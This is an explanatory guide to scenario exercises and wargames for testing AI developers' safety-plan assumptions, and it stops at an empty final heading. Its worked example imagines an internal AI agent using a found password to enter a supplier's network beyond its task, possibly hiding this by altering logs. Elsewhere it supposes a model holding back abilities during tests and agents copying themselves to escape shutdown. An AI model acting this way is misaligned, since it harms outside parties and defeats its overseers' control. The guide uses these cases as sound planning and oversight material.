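# Scenario exercises for testing AI developers' assumptions about capability jumps, deployment and supply

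## What these exercises are and which assumptions they test

A scenario exercise tests a plan against an imagined but specified course of events. Analysts can work through the events on paper, or people can take roles and make decisions as the events unfold. Armed forces, oil companies and disaster agencies have used these exercises for decades, and companies that build AI models now hold them too. Most of the published exercises involve government officials or mixed groups, and developers publish little about their own.

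Suppose a company tests its models every three months for the ability to break into computer networks. The score has risen about two points a month for two years, and the company has scheduled its security work to match. Then a new model scores thirty points higher than the last one. The safeguards for a model of that strength are half-built, researchers inside the company have already been using it for a week, and the sales team has promised it to customers. The company ran its tests properly, but it based the schedule on a wrong assumption about the pace of progress. In a scenario exercise, the company's managers face this situation as a hypothetical and have to decide what they would do.

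A developer's safety plan rests on three kinds of assumption. The first is that progress is steady between tests, with no capability jump, meaning a gain much larger than the recent trend predicts for the time elapsed. The second is that the company controls who uses a model, for what, and from when. It can lose that control if thieves copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that let anyone with enough computing power run the model. It can also lose control through internal deployment, where its own staff use a model for testing or research before or without a public release. The third is that chips, electricity and money keep arriving roughly as budgeted. A supply shock can be a shortage or a surplus. A company that loses funding may cut its safety staff or rush a release to earn revenue. One that suddenly gains chips can train a far stronger model before its safeguards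 are ready, so a supply shock can also cause a capability jump.

A plan contains hundreds of assumptions, most of which can fail without much harm. The assumptions worth testing in an exercise are the load-bearing ones, whose failure would force a major change in the plan.

### Why a safety framework is a plan made of assumptions

Developers set out much of their safety planning in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Under a framework's core rules, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place before releasing it or, in some cases, before training it further. The level of ability that triggers a rule is called the capability threshold. For example, a threshold for biological weapons might be that the model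 gives substantial help to someone with only basic scientific training, and the matching safeguards might be filters on its answers and stronger defences against theft of its weights.

Tests come at intervals and safeguards take time to build, so a careful company starts building when a model reaches an alarm level set below the threshold. How far below depends on how fast the company assumes models will improve. If they improve by *g* points a month, tests are *I* months apart, and safeguards take *B* months to build, the margin between alarm and threshold has to be at least *g* × (*I* + *B*). This covers the worst case, in which a model passes the alarm level just after a test, the company finds out *I* months later, and it then needs another *B* months to build the safeguards. With progress of two points a month, tests three months apart and six months of building, the margin is 18 points.

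If progress doubles to four points a month, the same 18 points last four and a half months. Up to three of those months can pass before the next test, so the company may have only six weeks to do six months of work. Those six weeks are the warning time, the period between the developer noticing that a threshold is near and the model crossing it. A single jump of 30 points from just below the alarm level leaves no warning time. Real scores are much less regular, but a similar calculation applies to any policy built on periodic tests.

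The same rule also depends on the other two families of assumptions. "Before release" protects people only if the danger starts at release, which is false if staff are already running the model on sensitive work or someone has stolen it. *B* stays at six months only while the company can pay the engineers and spare the computing power.

Developers also make assumptions about which dangers to plan for. Convergence Analysis, a research group, noted in a post on scenario planning for AI that an early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered only two: misuse, and models that act and replicate on their own. A company could keep every promise in such a policy and still face a danger the policy did not list.

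In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985), a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, explained why better forecasting is only a partial remedy. Forecasts are right more often than not, and he thought this made them dangerous. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, he argued, so their forecasts work for years and then fail at the major shifts, when managers need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the economy would grow by 2.1 per cent the following year, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent. A developer that extrapolates from its past test results faces the same danger, even though the trend may well hold for the next two models.

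### Where the method comes from

Wargames are the older half of the tradition. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces them to late eighteenth-century Prussia, where officers used them to learn strategy without the casualties. Enthusiasts most often cite the games played at the US Naval War College between the world wars, which led to an alternative plan for a Pacific war, a step-by-step advance through the Japanese-held Mandated Islands. *Wargaming for Innovation* (Rubel, 2019) notes that officers with authority still had to decide to accept the results and act on them, as the games could not predict the war and did not prescribe the new plan.

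In the 1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked closely with the military, built competing versions of a "Cold War Game". In the mathematicians' version, players chose from a fixed menu of moves, and rules dictated the consequences. In the social scientists' version, players described in words whatever they would do, and a moderator decided what followed, which is called adjudication. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) treats this split as the basic division among wargames and places most of today's tabletop exercises on the social scientists' side. It defines a wargame broadly, as a reality-based decision-making game, which need not have an adversary or concern war.

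Written scenarios also came out of RAND. According to Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, the RAND strategist Herman Kahn refined scenario planning after the Second World War as a group process for planning under uncertainty, and Pierre Wack later adapted it for business at Shell.

Wack's own account is useful because much of it describes failures. In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead, which its designers had unknowingly designed for a world of "more of the same". Company studies of the more distant future then suggested that oil would change from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. Wack, who worked at the French subsidiary, knew of Kahn's approach and tried it. He built four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open its oil market, but they produced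 only obvious and conflicting advice. A later set of four scenarios for the whole group was internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but top management could not use it.

The next round started from the actors. Shell's planners worked out that Iran's oil reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, and concluded that Iran would at some point stop expanding production and start pushing up the price. Managers could reason about this because they could see who would do what, and why.

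The magazine's introduction to Wack's article credits the scenarios with preparing Shell's management for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing, and business writers have repeated the story ever since. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a historical study of the company's scenario archives, treats this story as partly myth. It finds that Shell also used the scenarios to answer oil-producing states and environmentalists who argued that oil was a limited resource, and to persuade governments and the public that the company had a lasting role. Even a sympathetic account in the Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Shell's method was never really about prediction. The two readings can both be true, which is a reason to ask whom any company wrote its published scenarios for.

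Businesses also adopted wargames, for example to rehearse supply disruptions and cyberattacks. Wargames about AI came later. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tried out a first role-play on AI strategy. Over the next two years, the project held more than 30 events with 3 to 70 people each. Players mostly chose their own roles, from presidents to technology executives, and could attempt any action. A game ran for four to eight turns, each representing a year or two, and the facilitator judged the outcomes, sometimes using a random number generator. In 2019, a design workshop turned the format into a structured tabletop exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, which groups from AI companies have since played.

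### Four forms and what they cost

Written scenario analysis needs no players. Analysts pick the most important uncertainties, combine their possible values into a handful of futures, and check how the plan fares in each. An example from Convergence Analysis combines three dates for human-level AI with three degrees of difficulty in making AI safe, which yields nine futures. The number of combinations grows quickly as variables are added. One study of European competition law had five variables and 486 combinations, so it examined each variable separately and missed how they interact. Reasoning through the combinations by hand is practical for at most four to six variables. A developer's three families of assumptions, with only two settings each, make eight futures, which a small team can manage.

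A written analysis is limited because its authors also have to write everyone else's reactions. Avin and colleagues argue that a lone expert struggles to get beyond a linear story when several parties respond to one another. Drawing on earlier research, they list the conditions that favour role-play: outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, the available choices are unclear, many complex organisations may have to work together, large changes are likely, and the parties are in conflict. A theft of model weights, with a government, a rival and a board of directors all reacting, meets nearly all of these conditions. A spreadsheet is enough to work out how long a company can pay its electricity bill after a price rise, since that question meets almost none of them.

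*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) compares three played forms of exercise by length. One of them, the decision game, takes an hour or two. Participants read a prompt, answer questions about what they would do, and explain their reasoning to the facilitator. Their decisions do not usually change the story, so there is little or nothing to adjudicate, and the game works about as well by video call as in person. It is good for gathering many people's judgements with few resources and for finding out which scenarios deserve more effort.

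A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session, lasting hours, in which people in assigned roles decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. It takes more preparation, though a single facilitator can often run it. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from FEMA, the US disaster-response agency, distinguishes a basic version from an advanced one. In the basic version the group discusses a list of problems in a fixed situation, while in the advanced version the situation changes through injects, which are new information or events introduced during play. The organisers get a record of where the group hesitated or disagreed, and where people consulted the plan and found nothing.

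Multi-day wargames model complicated interactions best, but they also cost the most. They can last more than a week, take from several months to over a year to plan, and need a team of adjudicators, facilitators and note-takers. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) describes the largest military ones as involving tens to hundreds of participants and covering logistics and diplomacy as well as combat. Planners can then examine one part of the outcome more closely in a smaller game.

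More detailed games take more time and money, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the most detailed game is not always the right one. If an AI developer has a new model every few months, a wargame that takes a year to prepare may test a plan the company has already replaced.

### What an exercise is for

Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, sorts policy games into four kinds by purpose. Hogan and Brennen explain that the kinds differ by whether the aim is to understand a problem or to address it, and by whether research on the problem is at an early or a mature stage.

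System exploration games are used early on, when organisers are trying to understand a problem, to draw out how experts think it works and how it may develop. A developer might bring together its security, research, product and finance staff and ask how news of a capability jump would travel through the company, who would hear first and who could stop what. Alternative conditions games are used at a later stage. Players face the same decision under different circumstances, and the organisers compare their choices. For example, one group of executives might be told that a model will cross a threshold in nine months, and another that it will do so in three weeks. Any difference in their decisions shows how much the plan depends on warning time.

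Innovation games look for options that nobody has considered yet. For example, players might lose half their chips overnight and be barred from delaying safety tests, the usual response. Drawing on military education, Bartels warns that the famous naval innovations came from years of repeated games, with changes to the scenario, roles and rules, and a standing staff to analyse the results between rounds. A company is therefore unlikely to get a new strategy from one afternoon of play.

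Evaluation games judge the players' actions against a standard, which for a developer can be its own safety framework. The organisers give executives a test result past the framework's threshold, put them under commercial pressure, and see whether they do what the company has publicly promised. Of the purposes a game can serve, this is the closest to an audit and the easiest to corrupt. Rubel warns that a game designed to validate an idea that top leaders favour will validate it, whether or not it has merit. The warning also applies to a safety team that designs the test of its own framework.

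The purpose of an exercise also limits what its organisers can expect to learn. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad, open questions tend to produce a list of topics for later analysis, while focused questions tend to produce a more specific hypothesis.

AI companies mostly use "red-teaming" to mean attacks on a model, in which testers try to make it give harmful answers or misbehave, and engineers then repair the model or its filters. In the red-team exercises described here, people attack a plan and its assumptions. They might look for a way the company could pass every scheduled test and still lose control of a dangerous model, for instance because staff gave it wide access to internal systems between two tests. A filter would not fix that problem, so the company would have to change the test schedule or the access rules.

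Drills are the other closely related type of exercise. FEMA describes a drill as a supervised activity, usually used to validate one specific function in one organisation, and requires clear plans and people trained in them beforehand. A drill can show that a plan is impossible to carry out as written, but it is a poor way to discover that the plan has the wrong aim. For example, a developer can drill its engineers until they can cut off all outside access to a model within the hour. It should use a tabletop exercise to examine whether this helps when a copy of the weights is already on someone else's computers, and would do well to hold that exercise before the drill.

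## Finding the assumptions in a plan and writing a scenario against them

A developer's framework seldom lists its assumptions, so someone has to find them before an exercise can test them. RAND researchers developed a procedure for this around 1990, while helping the US Army plan its doctrine as far as 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into one most likely future, but after the collapse of the Soviet empire no single future looked very likely. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed that planners start instead from the assumptions they had already made, which they could know. The method improves an existing plan in five steps.

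### Assumption-based planning

The first step is to list the assumptions, meaning any assertions about the future that underlie what the organisation does or plans to do. Assertions count whether or not they are true, because people often treat their own judgements as facts. Planners read the documents, question the people who wrote them and listen to what colleagues say in meetings. They look mainly for statements that record a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful because an army could have stressed defence, so its preference must rest on something it expects about the world. A promise to produce excellent soldiers doesn't help, because no army would plan to produce bad ones. Similarly, a developer's promise to test its models every three months reveals more than a promise to take safety seriously.

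Unstated assumptions are harder to find and usually matter more. Planners have to argue from the weight of the evidence that a plan contains one, by showing that the plan relies on something, would suffer without it, and makes no provision for its absence. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, eight of them unstated. Of the examples it published, the team considered only the unstated ones arguably important.

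The second step is to mark the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, introduced the term "load-bearing" for what the 1993 report had called "important". The Army expected to fight alongside allies, but that assumption was not load-bearing because it would have fought in much the same way without them. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the doctrine made little sense if they did not.

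An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event, even an unlikely one, could break it within the period the plan covers. For decades the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Planners could imagine several ways for that to end, such as a Soviet conquest, a European request to leave or a change in American opinion. It was the disappearance of the Soviet threat that ended it, which few people would have picked as the most plausible way. To help experts think beyond current trends, the RAND team asked 16 of them to imagine that they had just woken from a 30-year sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did, and the questions showed which changes the experts thought possible and relevant. Dewar and colleagues wanted people who knew the organisation well for the first step, but thought outsiders were almost better for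 this one.

If the list grows too long, planners can rank the assumptions by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by the probability that it fails.

The third step is to choose signposts. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake, but few events are both. In one Army scenario, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Nobody would fake a UN intervention, but a single intervention would be weak evidence of such a change, and the planners could not name any event that would be conclusive. Shell found better signposts when it considered building a North Sea gas platform that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Its planners feared that Soviet reform would open Europe to cheap Soviet gas, so they listed politicians and economists who might lead such a reform. The list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan.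 In 1985, Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser.

The last two steps produce shaping actions, which protect an assumption, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar illustrates the difference with a man with an unreliable car and a dinner date on Friday. Taking the car to the garage is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour today whether he could borrow hers is a hedging action. Hedging takes more work because planners must imagine the failure in some detail to see what would help. RAND therefore recommends writing a scenario for each broken assumption at this point.

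No organisation has the resources to take every action at once, so planners also need to decide when to act. If an assumption could fail *T* years from now at the earliest and the action takes *L* years, the organisation can wait *T* − *L* years before starting. If the assumption is safe for 25 years and the action takes eight, it can wait 17 years, but if both figures are 20, it has to start today. A signpost allows a longer wait only if it gives at least *L* years' warning. The developer in the earlier example had six weeks of warning and needed six months to build safeguards, so it could not wait for the signpost before starting to build.

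Evidence that the method works comes mostly from its inventors. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove a planning method effective in the short term, so they ask instead whether planners find it useful. Dewar also describes a case from late 2000, when his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed an endless boom. The head of planning was taken aback, then agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

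### Premortems and the key assumptions check

Employees often know about a weakness in a plan but keep quiet, so reading alone won't reveal it. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem for this problem. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, including those they would normally think impolite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. In one session on software for planning air campaigns, a man who had said nothing through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that the program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

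Klein cites a 1989 experiment in which imagining that an event had already happened raised people's ability to identify reasons for it correctly by 30 per cent. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the experiment counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. He calls the research thin but describes two later experiments. In one, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In the other, 101 programme managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo, based on a real project. The premortem teams found more risks that a panel judged both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the rare and serious problems that the real project's planners had missed. This is the most persuasive of the three results because the teams' answers could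 be checked against a real project, although only one.

In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) report using premortems on American defence strategies. Miller led a team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts, and he says the team learned something new from every premortem. They also worried that internal opponents would use the results against the strategy, that someone would leak them, and that participants would water the plan down in a futile effort to remove all risk. So they held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. An AI developer has similar reasons for discretion, but without a record, nobody can later check whether it fixed the problems the group found.

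The key assumptions check comes from intelligence analysis and tests a conclusion about the facts. Artner, Girven and Bruce describe it in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* as a systematic effort to bring out and question the assumptions behind an analyst's reading of the evidence. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, a short guide, analysts write out their current conclusion where everyone can see it, list every premise that must be true for it to hold, and challenge the premises one by one. The guide recommends doing this at the start of a project, or whenever a group has worked on a question long enough to become set in its views.

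A developer might conclude that a new model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. That conclusion would depend on several premises, for example that the testers got the best out of the model, that the test questions resemble the real work, and that the model did not hold back its abilities during the test. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether techniques of this kind correct the errors they target. Some studies they cite found that appointing a devil's advocate, a related technique, made people more confident in the view they already preferred. A half-hearted assumptions check could plausibly have the same effect.

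The three techniques find different faults. At a developer that tests its models every three months, analysts doing a key assumptions check would ask whether the last test score was right. In a premortem, an engineer might admit that colleagues start using new models before the tests are finished, which no document records. Neither exercise is likely to bring out a belief that everyone in the room shares, such as that progress will stay steady, because nobody thinks to doubt it. Assumption-based planning has a better chance, since planners ask what the schedule takes for granted and invite outsiders to say how the schedule could fail. It is also the only one of the three that routinely gives the company warning signs to watch for. But it takes longer than a premortem, which fits into an afternoon.

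### Scenario scrutiny

Writing a scenario can show how a plan would play out once rivals and governments respond to it, which a list of assumptions does not. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project (best known for the narrative forecast *AI 2027*), recommends that anyone with a policy proposal write a plausible course of events in which the proposal makes the world better, asking "what happens next?" at every stage. The places where the scenario becomes hard to write are the proposal's weak points.

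Some proposals are too vague to write a scenario about. A call for democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do almost any mental work a person can), loses its appeal when someone has to describe who does what. Others stop too early. Many strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the group quotes the writer Gwern asking what the winner would then do with a one-year lead: sabotage the Chinese programmes, bargain, or simply enjoy the economic growth. Still others rest on a bad analogy, such as plans to retrain workers as governments did in earlier waves of automation. An AI that can do all office work may soon do the jobs people retrain for.

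Optimistic premises are easier to miss, and the most common is that some other party will fail to pursue its own interests. To catch this, the group asks at each stage whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Countries that sign a treaty to slow down AI, for example, would probably look for ways out of it. One commenter objected that leaders often act from pride or whim, so a scenario full of rational governments may be less realistic. The group answers that actors may depart from their interests in a scenario as long as the writer explains why.

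Writing a scenario also exposes contradictions. In a scenario of its own, the group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. It then noticed that a reliable agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. The group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and its real policy priorities changed as well.

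The group's most contested example concerns liability law. It is set in 2027, in the world of *AI 2027*, where a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses a system called Agent-4 internally to do its research 50 times faster, without knowing whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If OpenBrain carries on, it may lose control of Agent-4, and if it shuts Agent-4 down, it gives up the lead. In the scenario, Congress made developers strictly liable in 2026, so they must pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were not careless. The group argues that the law makes no difference to what OpenBrain does next, because a company that expects either to win the race or to lose everything has little reason to worry about a lawsuit.

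### Does failing in one scenario show that a policy is bad?

The example is convincing as an argument about that moment in the story, but it does not show that liability law is a bad policy, and the AI Futures Project does not quite claim that it does. The group accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could reject the scenario, and that liability may be worth having as part of a larger package. It criticizes people who expect a race with unreliable AI and recommend liability anyway.

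How much the failure matters depends on how likely the scenario is. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a race like OpenBrain's, a 30 per cent chance that misuse will be the main danger, and a 10 per cent chance of something milder. Suppose also that a liability law would prevent no harm in the race, 20 units in the misuse scenario and 5 in the milder one. Its expected benefit is 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 5, or 6.5 units. If the official instead puts the race at 95 per cent, misuse at 4 and the milder future at 1, the benefit falls to 0.85. The law fails in the same scenario under both estimates, but it could be well worth adopting under the first and hardly worth it under the second.

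The story also begins too late to test the law fairly. A law passed in 2026 would have had a year to influence OpenBrain's insurers, its board and its decision to rely on Agent-4. The group grants that the law might have prevented some risky public releases. To measure the law's effect, a writer would have to tell the story from 2026 twice, with and without the law, and compare the endings.

The liability example also does not match the general rule the group draws from it. Under the rule, it is a bad sign if the author of a proposal cannot write any plausible scenario in which the proposal solves the hard problems. The example shows only that liability fails in one scenario that somebody else chose, which is a much weaker finding. Passing the test also proves little, since a skilled writer can make most policies succeed on paper. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits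 with a bid, which the client should insist on seeing but should not treat as enough reason to award the contract.

Vivid scenarios can also mislead, because people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. The AI Futures Project warns that writers may come to believe in their own scenario for this reason. Artner and colleagues mention two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of scenarios reply that intelligence agencies use them to lay out several possible futures, not to make predictions. That defence doesn't apply to someone who rejects a policy because of a single scenario, since doing so makes sense only if the scenario is likely.

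This kind of test is a bigger challenge to a safety framework than to a liability law, whose supporters can say it was only meant to help a little. A framework is supposed to keep the risks from a company's models acceptably low, so even one plausible scenario in which the company follows every rule and disaster still happens counts against it, even if that scenario has only a modest chance of coming true.

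### Ways to build the scenario

The quickest way to build a set of scenarios is to cross two uncertainties, as Wack did in his early French scenarios. The resulting four futures fit on one page, and managers can remember them. But they vary only those two uncertainties. If a developer crosses fast or slow progress with plentiful or scarce chips, for example, none of the scenarios covers theft of its models.

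A writer who works period by period, as in scenario scrutiny, can include as many factors as the story needs. Each event has to follow from the last, so gaps in the reasoning are easier to see. But a single story follows one path, and readers cannot tell which details its author is sure of or which ones the conclusion depends on. The AI Futures Project therefore writes several scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points, though each takes a lot of work.

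The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote a set of AI scenarios mainly for policymakers. Its team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another, and defined each precisely enough to answer yes or no. "Automated AI R&D", for instance, meant AI agents able to make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. The nine factors have 512 possible combinations. The team went through these in pairs and triplets, discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. They then wrote the storylines out year by year, giving related ones the same opening until some event separated them, and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts.

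In the first draft, an arms race between the United States and China always led to open conflict. After the experts commented, the team added an ending in which the two powers settle into a long standoff. The filtering is more open to question, because one judgement can remove many futures. The team decided that the arms race would not happen without automated AI research, and that decision alone eliminates 128 of the 512 combinations. They also dropped futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they thought these futures were possible but less useful to policymakers.

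A developer would have to choose its own factors. The Centre's nine exclude, among others, a sudden leap to superhuman AI, protection against model theft, chip shortages, and a company crossing one of its own thresholds without safeguards in place. The Centre left these out mostly because they act through other factors on its list, and some still appear in its scenarios. For a developer, though, they are close to a list of the assumptions its plan most depends on. The Centre also kept industry people out of its expert group to preserve its independence, and the work took from August 2024 to April 2025, longer than the gap between model releases at many companies.

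Dewar's approach of building each scenario around a broken assumption is the most efficient way to test one company's plan, because every scenario is then relevant to the plan. It works well with period-by-period writing, since the broken assumption supplies the subject and asking what happens next keeps the story plausible. The more systematic methods are better at finding dangers unrelated to anything in the plan.

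### A worked example

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. Models at the higher "Critical" level also need safeguards during development. OpenAI chose to tie the safeguards for High models to deployment, but could have tied them to an earlier moment, such as first use by its own staff. This choice rests on at least five assumptions. The scores below run from 1 to 3 and are illustrative judgements, which a company would replace with its own.

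| Assumption | Importance | Chance of failure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severe harm happens before the date the company counts as deployment | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Tests show that a model has reached High before that date | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Managers hold back a finished product until the safeguards are ready | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| The company can tell when safeguards reduce the risk "sufficiently" | 2 | 3 | 6 |
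| The capabilities on the company's list include the one that does the damage | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first assumption is the weakest because it can fail without anything unusual happening. Engineers want the newest model as soon as it exists, and the company gains from letting them use it. The rule alone also doesn't specify whether their use counts as deployment. A scenario against this assumption might run as follows.

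On a Monday in March, the company finishes training a new model. The testers ask for three weeks to test it, but the engineers get access that afternoon because the next project is late and the new model writes better code than the old one. By Thursday, 300 engineers are using it, often as an agent that can run programs and work alone for hours.

In the second week, an engineer tells the model to repair a broken data feed and goes home. The fault is in a supplier's network. The model finds the supplier's password in an old file, logs in and changes the settings. In the morning the feed works, and the engineer does not ask why. Other agents find a note about the repair and start using the same password.

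In the third week, the testers report that the model has reached High in cybersecurity. Managers postpone the release until the safeguards for customers are ready, as the rule requires. Two days later, the supplier calls to say that someone has been inside its network for ten days. The head of security wants to switch the model off, but the head of research says 300 people cannot meet their deadlines without it. The chief executive has an hour to decide before the supplier's lawyers call back.

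The story meets the equilibrium test reasonably well, because everyone in it follows an ordinary incentive and nobody breaks the rule on deployment. Two signposts follow from the story. The first is that more than 20 people outside the testing team have access to a model whose tests are unfinished. This is easy to see in access records and happens before any harm. The second is a confirmed case of an internal agent using a password or entering a computer that its task did not cover. A single case is enough, but it comes late, and an agent able to alter the logs could hide it. The security team should watch for both signposts, rather than the research team, which benefits from early access.

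A shaping action would be to keep the model with the testers until they finish. As a hedge, the company could decide who has the authority to switch off an internal model, and store passwords where agents cannot read them. Under the timing rule, it should do both before the next model arrives, because the second signpost may give no warning.

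## How a live exercise is run

The story about the supplier's password stops when the chief executive has an hour to decide. In a live exercise, the players make that decision, and they may do something no writer expected. A developer could turn the password story into an afternoon's tabletop exercise by following the steps used in the published AI exercises.

### From the question to the briefing

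The organisers start with a question, and its wording determines where the game begins. In the password game, the question might be whether managers would switch off an internal model that 300 engineers depend on. If play opens with the supplier's phone call, the players will argue about whether to switch the model off and may never ask why the engineers had it before the tests were complete. An organiser who suspects that the access rule is the real weakness has to start the game on the Monday, when the engineers ask for access.

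The next step is to assign roles. A party that nobody plays can do only what the facilitator thinks of on its behalf. If nobody plays the supplier, for example, the facilitator decides how patient its lawyers are. Merging roles also limits what can happen. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a participant's account of one session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, reports that a single player represented the entire AI safety community. This reduces the number of players needed, but the community cannot split into factions.

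For the more structured version of their game, Avin and colleagues wrote sheets with key information on each organisation and character. Players still knew some roles much better than others. Many had some idea what an American president cares about and can do, but not what the chief executive of a technology company or the head of an AI lab does. A developer's managers, by contrast, know their own jobs but would need a sheet on the government minister. Having them play each other's roles may also be useful. In an older experiment that Avin and colleagues cite, people given the same data produced significantly different forecasts depending on the role they played. A head of research who plays the head of security may find a test result more alarming than they would in their own role.

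The starting state is the list of what is true when play begins, including facts the players don't know yet. RAND sets its *Infinite Potential* exercises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology and world politics are otherwise much as they are today (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). This stops players from solving the problem with a convenient invention. For the password game, the organisers must decide whether the company already has a reliable way to cut off an internal model. If it does, the exercise tests whether managers are willing to use it; otherwise, it mostly tests how soon they notice that they don't have one.

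How much players learn in advance varies a lot. For some of their early role-plays, Avin and colleagues had the facilitator spend 15 to 30 minutes with each player beforehand working out the role. For others, they asked players to do their own reading. RAND's players prepare nothing. An expert briefs them at the start of each turn and takes questions, and their imaginary staffs present courses of action. Ready-made options save time in a short session, but they encourage players to overlook options that aren't on the list. Even an invitation can give too much away. If it announces an exercise on runaway internal models, the managers will suspect the model within a minute, whereas in real life they would probably spend the first day looking for a human hacker.

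### Turns, secret moves and injects

Play proceeds in turns, each representing a period of simulated time. In the role-plays that Avin and colleagues describe, players negotiate with one another and choose private and public actions, and the facilitator then updates everyone on the state of the world. The facilitator is told about private actions, but the other players see only their effects, if anything. In the password game, the head of research could agree in the meeting to switch the model off and then privately tell an engineer to keep a copy running. If the organisers allow only public moves, nobody can secretly break an agreement, and the plan will look more reliable than it is.

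Avin and colleagues ask players to be realistic without being too conservative. As a rule of thumb, one in ten of a player's actions should be something they think the real person would have only a 10 per cent chance of doing. If everyone always chose the most likely action, the game would be more predictable than the real world.

The organisers also need a rule for what happens when a team cannot agree. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game about a Russian drilling platform that had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from 12 NATO countries had 30 minutes a turn to reach a majority (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, although individual countries could still act. The real NATO needs all its members to agree, so the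 alliance could act more easily in the game. The management team in the password game may also be divided. If the model keeps running until everyone agrees to stop it, one stubborn player can keep it running, so the organisers should use the company's real rule.

Injects can follow a script or respond to what the players have done. RAND uses a script. In its Robot Insurgency scenario, the first turn opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through networks around the world and are taking control of factories. Every group faces this same crisis whatever it decided in the first turn, which makes the groups easier to compare, but the exercise cannot show whether a better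 first decision would have helped.

Withholding information from players can shape an exercise's findings. RAND's players wanted better ways to identify an attacker, after a first turn in which the organisers had kept the attacker's identity from them. The request is sensible, since real attackers hide too, but if the organisers had named the attacker at once, the players would probably have ranked some other need first. The organisers of the password game face a similar choice when they script the supplier's phone call. If the supplier sends logs proving that the model broke in, hardly any manager will leave it running. If the supplier says only that somebody has been inside the network for ten days, the managers have to decide while still in doubt, which is a harder and more realistic test.

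### Adjudication

In a simple tabletop exercise, the facilitator alone decides what follows from the players' moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that if players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity, the organisers can appoint a "white cell", one or more people whose role is to adjudicate. In a matrix game, the adjudicator uses a table to compare the resources each side has or commits to an action, which makes the ruling less subjective.

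Suppose the managers in the password game order the engineers to switch the model off. The facilitator could reasonably rule that this works and the crisis ends, or that one of the agents had already started a copy on a different machine and the crisis continues. Either ruling largely settles whether the company's plan appears to have worked. It is fairer to ask the engineers before the session how likely a shutdown is to succeed, write down the figure, and roll a die in front of the players. If the engineers say 70 per cent, the shutdown works when a ten-sided die shows 1 to 7. Players who think 70 per cent is too high can say so, and the company can then investigate who is right.

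### Debrief and record

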